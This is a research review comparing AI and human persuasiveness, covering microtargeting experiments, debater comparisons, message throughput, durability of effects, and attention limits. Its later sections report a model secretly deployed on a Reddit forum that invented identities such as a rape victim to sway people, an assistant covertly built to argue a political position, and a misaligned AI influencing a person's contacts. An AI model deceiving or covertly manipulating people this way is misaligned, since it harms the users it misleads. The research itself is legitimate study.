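Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short charity appeals written by GPT-4.5 and by people. Each reader saw six appeals for six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were general, and others were tailored to one of 24 types of reader, defined by age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first study, with 658 readers, 16 students trained in behavioural science wrote the human appeals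 from the same profiles and instructions as the model.

GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the students' posts, 14.2% of the bonus per post against 12.7%, but there was no sign that GPT-4.5 gained more from the profiles than the students did (P = 0.96 for the interaction). The second study had 642 readers and gave the human writers better conditions. Its 164 writers addressed people like themselves, and the ten most successful won $10 each. GPT-4.5 still raised more, 13.3% against 10.5%, and again neither side gained significantly more from personalization than the other.

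Readers could also like or dislike each post, scored from −1 to 1. In the second study, personalization raised the average for human posts from 0.34 to 0.43, while GPT-4.5's rose from 0.65 to 0.68, a difference that could be chance. If anything, the human writers gained more, but their scores had more room to rise, and they knew far more about their readers than the four facts in a profile.

Caffier and colleagues also included the control that the debates lacked. Two of the six posts each reader saw, one by GPT-4.5 and one by a person, were written for the wrong sort of reader. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post for young, secular, left-leaning women. GPT-4.5's mismatched posts averaged 0.46, compared with 0.65 for its general posts, while mismatched human posts did about as well as general ones. The mismatch could only have hurt GPT-4.5's posts if it had worked the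 profile into them. GPT-4.5 therefore made more visible use of the data than people did, but its posts written with correct data did little or no better than its general posts.

The policy game by Moore and colleagues suggests the opposite. Human persuaders earned a $1 bonus for each success, at least when the targets were people, so they had more reason to try than the debaters. In the table, "hidden" means the persuader had to ask or guess what the target knew and wanted, and "shown" means the persuader could see it.

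| Target | o3, hidden | o3, shown | People, hidden | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

OpenAI's o3 gained more than people in all three experiments, but only the result with the bot is robust. With role-players, the difference in gains was not significant (P = 0.40). With people's own values, the difference was significant (P = 0.043), but not after correcting for multiple hypotheses or when Moore and colleagues excluded fewer games. The 94% figure is 17 out of only 18 games. The gain with the bot was also large in large part because o3 started at just 6%.

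Moore and colleagues also worked out which of the games with role-players would have persuaded the bot, a stricter test of whether persuaders chose the right facts to disclose. Seeing the target's knowledge and values raised o3's score from 2% to 17%, while people's went from 2% to 0%. These percentages come from a handful of games, but they suggest that o3 aimed its disclosures better with the data. Since o3 persuaded 66% of the role-players in that condition, most of its success must have come from something other than choosing the right facts.

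The charity and policy experiments may have reached different results because they gave persuaders different kinds of information. Moore and colleagues told persuaders what the target knew and wanted in the decision being discussed, so a persuader could work out which facts to mention. Knowing that a reader is over 55 and religious is much less help in choosing a cancer appeal that will move her, and the information may have offered little to either AI or human persuaders. The six facts in the debates fall somewhere in between, since a person's politics predicts their views on taxes fairly well but not their views on the penny. But the experiments also differ in format, model and outcome, and the writer of a charity post can't adjust to a reply.

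## How much does microtargeting add to a good general message?

Information about a listener helps a persuader only if it changes what the persuader says. A campaign can send everyone its best general message without knowing anything about them, so microtargeting helps only if people respond differently to the same message. Salvi and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed the assumption that they do. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite evidence that political messages tend to sway different groups similarly.

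Tailoring the message helps only if different people have different best messages. Suppose one advert moves young people by 8 points and older people by 2, while a second moves them by 4 and 1. Young people respond much more strongly to both adverts, but the first works better for both groups, so the campaign should show it to everyone. Knowing people's ages might still help the campaign decide whom to contact.

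### When one message suits nearly everyone

Suppose a campaign has two messages, A and B. Each person moves 5 points towards the campaign's position if they get the message that suits them, and 4 points if they get the other one. In one audience, A suits 95% of people and B suits the rest. In another, each message suits half.

| What the campaign does | Average shift if A suits 95% | Average shift if A suits 50% |
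|---|---|---|
| Sends A to everyone | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Sends everyone the message that suits them | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Guesses from personal data and is right 90% of the time | 4.90 | 4.90 |

In the first audience, perfect knowledge of every person adds only 0.05 points, because 95% of people would have received the right message anyway. In general:

*largest possible gain = share of people whom the general message doesn't suit × how much better their best message works on them*

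The gain is 0.05 × 1 in the first audience and 0.5 × 1 in the second. If either factor is tiny, the gain is tiny too, however much the campaign knows.

The last row shows how personalization can backfire. A campaign that guesses the right message for each person with 90% accuracy sends the wrong one to one person in ten, while sending A to everyone in the first audience is wrong for only one in twenty. An ideal decision-maker would notice this and ignore the guesses, as Blackwell's theorem implies, but a language model told to tailor its message will still use them.

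### Early experiments

Targeting can work when a campaign knows how people have responded before. MIT News' *Study* describes experiments that Ben Tappin and colleagues published in 2023, using video adverts about an immigration bill and a universal basic income. They showed the adverts to more than 23,000 people and used the responses to build a statistical model of which adverts worked best on whom. They then used the model to choose adverts for some of about 5,000 new participants. Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Using up to four characteristics added nothing, and the benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies.

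Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could target people without any such record of responses. In their experiment, 8,587 Americans reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote on the spot to argue for a position on one of four political issues. GPT-4 had between one and nine correct facts about some readers, incorrect facts about others, and none about the rest, who read a general message. Compared with a control group that read nothing, the general messages raised support for the position by 6.20 points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the incorrectly targeted ones by 3.12.

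The difference between general and correctly targeted messages was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). But that P-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain from targeting of about −3.6 to +0.8 points, which is fairly good evidence against a large benefit. On sanctions on China and support for NATO, the targeted messages did significantly worse than the general ones. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which is consistent with zero.

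One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that GPT-4 had an inaccurate or stereotyped idea of what each group believes. That would make it like the campaign in the last row of the table, which knows true facts about people but draws the wrong conclusion too often. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with the two critics that their result doesn't rule out effective AI personalization. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and thought later experiments might find an advantage.

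Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also used GPT-4 and found no clear advantage for microtargeting. They ran two studies of about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. General messages, microtargeted messages and two kinds of conversation all moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. They also had a model summarise the core argument of each text in one sentence, and found that the arguments overlapped strongly across all the conditions. They regard this overlap as a strength of the design, because it separates the effect of how GPT-4 presented an argument from the effect of the argument itself. It also suggests that GPT-4 used information about people mostly to reword the same argument, when the main benefit of knowing someone may be in choosing a different one.

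Two other teams did find gains from matching messages to psychological profiles. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had fitted to the recipient's profile were significantly more influential than messages without personalization. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) covers one personality trait, openness to experience. People rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when the text matched their own level of openness. The effect was less than half as large for adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people as for real Facebook adverts, and it was not quite significant for GPT-3's versions.

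Simchon and colleagues compared adverts that fit the reader with adverts that don't, which doesn't show whether a fitted advert beats a good general one. In the example with messages A and B, the right message beats the wrong one by a full point in both audiences, but targeting adds only 0.05 points to the general message for the first audience. Simchon and colleagues' result therefore shows that personality matching has some effect, but not that a campaign would gain much by using it. The effect does seem hard to remove, since Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that personality-matched adverts kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

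### Three ways to personalize a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 UK adults across three experiments. In it, 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

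The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. The second was to train some models further on persuasive conversations from the first experiment, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. The third used a reward model, a separate model that predicts which reply is most likely to change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one, with or without the participant's details.

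Personalization added 0.43 points overall (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5%. Several other changes added much more, including some that involved post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text.

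| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods combined | 0.43 |
| Asking for facts and evidence, compared with just asking the model to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training open-weight models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
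| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Talking to GPT-4.5, compared with reading a message it wrote | 3.60 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's persuasive power in the near future will come less from personalization than from post-training and prompting. This is convincing for prompting, but for post-training it depends on the kind. Their reward model did little for commercial models, and its gain of 0.63 points is not clearly larger than the 0.43 from personalization. The two versions of GPT-4o differed far more in persuasiveness, but only OpenAI knows what it changed between them.

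Two of the tested strategies rely heavily on understanding the listener: connecting the argument to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Both were significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The 0.43 points may still understate how much it helps an AI to know its listener. Over seven turns, a chatbot that starts with no information can learn a great deal, since people who disagree often explain why. A participant who opposes a new housing estate because of the traffic will probably mention the traffic. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured only what a file on the participant adds to what the chatbot learns by talking, not the total value of information about the participant. Their experiments also had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether people would have gained more or less from the same file.

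### Charity appeals and adverts

In the two charity studies by Caffier and colleagues, correctly personalized posts raised more money than general ones only in the second. Neither the human writers nor GPT-4.5 clearly gained more from the readers' profiles. In the first study, correctly personalized posts raised no more than general ones, and posts written for the wrong sort of reader raised less. In the second, readers gave an average of 13.7% of their ten-cent bonus to a correctly personalized post, significantly more than the 11.1% they gave to a general one (P = 0.010). Wrongly personalized posts raised about as much as general ones, at 11.0%.

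Caffier and colleagues think personalization worked better in the second study because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first and only the human posts were new. If better human writing had made the difference, personalization should have helped the human posts more than GPT-4.5's, but its effect on donations was not significantly larger for the human posts. The second study may have been too small to detect such a difference, or the two studies' results may differ only by chance.

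The difference between 13.7% and 11.1% also may not be extra money for charity, because the six posts appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents. A personalized post may have taken money from the general posts beside it without making anybody more generous. A charity might benefit from personalizing its appeals while its competitors all send general ones, but much of that benefit could disappear if every charity did the same.

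*LLM-Generated Ads* compared adverts written by AI with adverts written by human experts. In the first study, 400 people judged adverts written for a particular personality trait, either openness or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). People whose personality matched the advert preferred the AI version to the human one 51.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second study, 800 people judged adverts that used techniques meant to work on anyone, such as quoting an authority or pointing out a product's popularity. They preferred the AI versions 59.1% of the time.

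The 51.1% comparison suggests that human experts could keep up with the AI when both were writing for a known type of person. Both sets of adverts were personalized, so the comparison can't show how much either writer gained from knowing the reader's personality. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as the second's use of pictures as well as text, so together they don't establish that AI is better than people at general persuasion but no better at personalization.

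### Personalized assistants

AI companies now personalize the assistants that people consult for advice. Three experiments from 2026 tested such assistants, with very different results.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The stocks had similar prospects, so no ranking was clearly correct, and the AI argued for a ranking it had been assigned. For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographics and values, while its recommendation and evidence stayed the same. This adaptation raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings towards the AI's. Adapting the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on their decisions.

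This is a much larger effect than anything in the political experiments. The estimate is imprecise, though. With 120 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 12 to 36 percentage points. The task probably also made people easy to persuade. Someone who sees little difference between three anonymous companies may rank them differently after hearing that one suits a cautious investor, but few people hold such weak views on immigration.

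Weak prior opinions can't be the whole explanation, because *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that personalization alone made an assistant less persuasive on a subject participants knew nothing about. The 407 participants read about an invented city that was considering a system of flood barriers. They saw experts' advice to set money aside for the system's risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral in tone and not personalized. A warm tone alone also made it less persuasive, but the warm, personalized version did about as well as the neutral, unpersonalized one. The number of people who reversed their decision did not differ detectably between versions.

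The two assistants personalized in different ways. The stock adviser changed which considerations it stressed, and a person's values bear directly on how much financial risk to take. The flood-barrier assistant told participants it would explain things in terms of their background, then used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. Comparing flood sensors to oven thermometers may appeal to a chef, but it gives her no new reason to reject the experts' advice. That difference could explain why one kind of personalization worked and the other didn't, though nobody has compared them on the same task.

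*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used much richer data. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the participant's answers to a survey that typically took 26 minutes, and a third had neither. Over the five days, participants changed their views of the chatbot's competence, its usefulness and how close they felt to it, mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. But the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular position, so the study doesn't show how persuasive it would have been with the same information.

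### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the persuader knew. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that personalizing by a trait shouldn't work on people who don't care about that trait, and that moral values or personality are more promising than demographics. This fits the weak results from personalizing by age, party and religion, and o3's large gain with the bot in the policy game. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the participant's own reasons for disagreeing, which are more relevant than personality, and the gain was still below one point. A large gain may require relevant data, but having such data evidently doesn't guarantee one.

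Personal data could help a persuader more in a single message than in a conversation, where the persuader can find out what the other person cares about. But if the data leads to a bad guess, the persuader can't correct it in a single message. Experiments with single messages have found both gains and losses from personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization, and most of the others it reviewed tested single messages, so until recently there was little evidence on personalized conversation.

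Studies also disagree because some measure how persuasive a message seems and others measure what people then think or do. Wei and colleagues treat these as separate outcomes, citing charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. In the experiments by Caffier and colleagues, a post's rated persuasiveness correlated at only 0.34 to 0.38 with the money it raised. Ratings can miss real effects as well as exaggerate them. The stock adviser changed people's rankings, and they said they felt more influenced, but they did not think it was more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. The small gains Simchon and colleagues found are all in ratings, so the effect on people's opinions could be smaller or larger.

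The quality of the general message may matter most to how much targeting appears to add. Suppose the campaign in the example had sent B to everyone in the audience where A suits 95% of people. The average shift would have been 4.05 points, and perfect targeting would have appeared to add 0.95. But 0.90 points of that would have come from replacing a poor general message with a good one, which takes no personal data. An experiment that compares personalized messages with a mediocre general one can overstate the benefit of targeting in the same way without anyone noticing. Tappin and colleagues avoided this by comparing targeting with the best advert from their first round, so their 70% is more impressive than a similar figure against an average advert would be.

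Most of these experiments are too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points. Argyle and colleagues designed theirs to detect differences of 2 points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations to get a margin of error of about 0.2 points. With 2,000 people, it would have been roughly 1.3 points. In a study that size, a true gain of 0.43 points would usually not be statistically significant, and when it was, the estimate would be several times too large. We should therefore expect small studies to find a mix of null results and substantial gains even if the true effect were always small and positive.

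### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments gave a persuader the kind of data a large technology company or data broker holds, such as years of messages, purchases, searches and movements. The most detailed file in a persuasion test contained an opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts. Assistants with access to much more data are already in use. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalize its advice.

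Rich data could change the result by revealing differences between people that demographics hide, for example that one voter cares about a hospital closure because her father was a patient there. They might also record how each person responded to earlier messages, the kind of information that made targeting work for Tappin and colleagues. But a model with years of someone's messages has more chances to choose the wrong detail, and the extra data won't help if the same argument would have worked best on nearly everyone.

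A good test would give an AI and skilled human persuaders the same long history of each person they are trying to persuade, then compare each persuader's tailored messages with its own best general message. It would also include a control group whose persuaders received somebody else's history.

Companies are better placed than academics to measure how much microtargeting adds. David Rand, who worked on the experiments with Tappin, told MIT News that a firm like Facebook can see whether people bought a product after an advert and keep improving its targeting, while political campaigns rarely learn whether they changed anyone's mind. A company that sells through a personalized assistant would have the customer's history, the conversation and the purchase in one place, so it could measure a gain of half a point and keep the result private.

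## Does AI persuade through knowing its audience or through more facts?

In the large UK experiments, asking a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive by a much larger margin than personalization did. Those experiments had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether facts also explain AI's lead over people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

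### Debaters, canvassers and ordinary people

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. The AI persuaders were well-known models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

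| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had more advantages than the human persuaders in most earlier studies. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each conversation also carried a bonus that depended on how well they did relative to the AI.

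Of these debaters, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Coaching improved their effect by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The table shows a drop of only half a point because its last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average across experiments.

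### Slowing the AI down

Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants an AI limited to about the debaters' pace, with replies that averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds.

The slowed AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. This is much better evidence of equality than a typical non-significant result, because the interval excludes a lead close to 4.1 points. The slowed AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37.

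The result shows that AI needed its higher throughput to beat the best human persuaders. But the limit changed several things at once. Participants got shorter messages, fewer facts and more time to think of objections. They also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore come from participants treating the slowed AI more like a person.

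### How much do the facts explain?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that throughput makes AI more persuasive by letting it make more factual claims. When they slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. AI's lead was also larger among participants who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if new facts were persuading them.

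However, the groups differed in many ways besides the number of claims, and the comparison between the debaters and the slowed AI doesn't fit the explanation well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues relate persuasiveness to the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 4.6 to 12 should add nearly as much as going from 12 to 37, which added 4.2 points.

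The debaters must therefore have persuaded people more with each claim, or with something other than claims. The number of claims probably explains much of why the unrestricted AI is more persuasive than the slowed one, but it doesn't predict well how a person compares with an AI at the same pace.

The claims also didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation between groups, less than the total number of claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

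Making more claims could persuade people in at least three ways. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong, or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right, but if it's the third, producing many claims quickly can replace knowledge of the audience.

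Suppose there are ten good arguments for a new housing estate, and each resident would respond to only one of them. A persuader who has room for three arguments and picks them at random will include the right one 30% of the time. Knowing which argument each resident cares about raises this to 100%. A persuader with room for all ten always includes the right one, so knowing the resident adds nothing.

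This would explain why personal details added so little to long AI conversations. It also implies that people, who can make only a few claims, should benefit most from knowing their audience. The debates with GPT-4 showed no sign of this, although the people in them had little time to use what they knew.

### Is throughput a skill?

Throughput counts as raw skill here because it helps a persuader who has no special data about the listener. But a campaign can buy some throughput. Six debaters sharing one account, each writing a paragraph, could together produce about 320 words in 95 seconds.

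The rules of the experiment also held people back. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but also forced debaters who had researched a topic for hours to retype every fact for each participant. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers could send 300 words almost immediately. Nobody knows how much of its lead AI would keep against such a worker.

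Delivering more facts in the same time is also a way of using information better, though the information is about the topic rather than the audience. A debater may know forty facts about hospital funding but have time to type only four. An AI that knows the same forty and delivers nearly all of them makes more use of that knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare people and AI using the same information, because the debaters relied on their own research and the AI on what it had learned in training.

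Throughput probably doesn't explain all of AI's lead over ordinary people. Even the slowed AI matched the coached debaters, who had about twice the effect of the ordinary online workers. This comparison is indirect, and the workers may have written less than the debaters, but it suggests that AI is also better than most people at choosing what to say in 55 words.

AI got this advantage without personal data about the listener, so stopping a campaign from buying voters' data would not remove it. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

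### Confidence as a rival explanation

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI persuades partly by sounding certain. In the main study of 1,242 people, some participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into an assigned answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

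| Answer the persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote only 14. But when Liu and colleagues analysed word count together with other features of the messages, only Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" significantly explained part of its lead.

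This isn't good evidence against volume. In that analysis, extreme words accounted for an estimated 1.4 points of Claude's lead of about 8. Word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used more extreme words than Claude but was less persuasive, and overall it wasn't significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first study. In the experiments with debaters, AI used fewer extreme words than people, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead.

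The quiz also shows how AI can lose its advantage. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point per question, while the humans remained as persuasive as they were at the start. Claude's decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. The rate at which quiz takers followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed confident of the right one. When a human persuader had done the same, it made almost no difference. People may fail to spot false claims about an unfamiliar policy, but they seem to trust an AI less after it argues for something they know is wrong.

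### Donations and fading effects

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also get people to give money. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The difference came mostly from larger gifts, but the AI also persuaded more people to give.

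The donations were real but very small, and someone who gives away 20p of an unexpected pound may not set up a monthly payment. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire. The largest difference was in prompting people to make concrete plans, and providing information about a donation's impact came third. The experiment did not include a slowed AI, so it can't show whether throughput caused the larger donations.

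The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero). The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting effect on opinions, but an organisation that wants a large effect on a particular day would need to talk to people shortly before it.

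### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people who were using it for something else. They built an assistant like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, but only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used a neutral assistant for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

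The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely participants' opinions varied. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Covert persuasion shifted support for payments of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, an effect that could easily be zero, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

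Part of the reason is that the assistant mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers, worried by low exposure, had added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. Assignment to the biased assistant raised the share of people who saw its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 on the people it reached. Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the effect, to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

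The rest of the difference comes from what the assistant did once it had an opening. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about a basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. More mentions didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. These results fit the idea that AI needs room for a lot of material, although a brief aside may also fail because the listener is thinking about something else.

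The tenfold difference is probably a little too large, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect up to eight weeks after the arguments appeared. Among people who'd had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was higher, at 0.14. That may not be only because the effect fades over time, since these people also differ from other participants in what they talk about.

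The assistant had weeks of conversations with its users to draw on, and the researchers had asked people who already used another AI to bring a summary of their preferences from it. Its brief remarks still weren't persuasive. However, no group used a covert persuader without this information, so the experiment can't show whether the information helped.

Velez and colleagues also argue that covert persuasion would drive users away. Participants with the biased assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They sent about as many messages as other participants, but this is weak evidence that they would have kept using it by choice, because the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

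The experiment may overstate or understate what a company could do. Few people have firm views on a basic income, and payment kept participants talking, both of which should make persuasion easier. But participants knew they might see persuasive material, and the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to be persuasive or accept a higher risk of detection.

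### Is attention the real limit?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. AI makes messages almost free to write, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that, with that cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

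Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the November 2026 US midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats in key races by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7%. Tadepalli calls the laboratory experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to listen.

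The response rate is much better evidence than the election results. Adverts aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by the full 12.9 points from the experiments, the average shift among the voters it contacted would have been only 0.2 points, too small to see in an election. We would expect the same result from a very persuasive system that almost nobody talks to, so it supports the argument about attention but doesn't show that AI is a weak persuader.

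In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch defines persuasion to include attracting attention, building relationships and starting movements, and by that standard places today's AI between the median person and the median professional, well below the level the debating results suggest.

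But Linch also thinks experiments can understate what AI can do, because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. In OpenAI's tests, human raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of arguments by users of a Reddit debating forum. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran the model on the forum, it invented identities such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lies helped.

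One of the two main replies to the argument about attention is that attracting attention is a skill, and AI may get better at it. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI could soon be substantially better at persuasion than the best human politicians and diplomats, and that the failure of a 2026 texting campaign is little evidence against this.

The other reply is that some AI systems won't need to look for an audience. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers an AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and that can influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person. Someone surrounded by such systems may be unable to avoid them. The experiment with the biased assistant is the closest test so far, and it suggests that having an audience isn't enough if the AI can only make passing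 remarks. But it tested one assistant on one subject, and participants could still get other views from friends, newspapers and other chatbots.

People do give an AI their full attention when they want its help with a decision. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits both sides and present true evidence for it. Binder expects that AI could become superhumanly good at this without any manipulation. Unlike a policy debate, this kind of persuasion depends on knowing the listener. A chatbot can give everyone the same facts about a basic income, but it can't tell whether a new mortgage would suit a customer unless it knows what she earns and owes.

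## Does information about the target make AI fraud more effective than human fraud?

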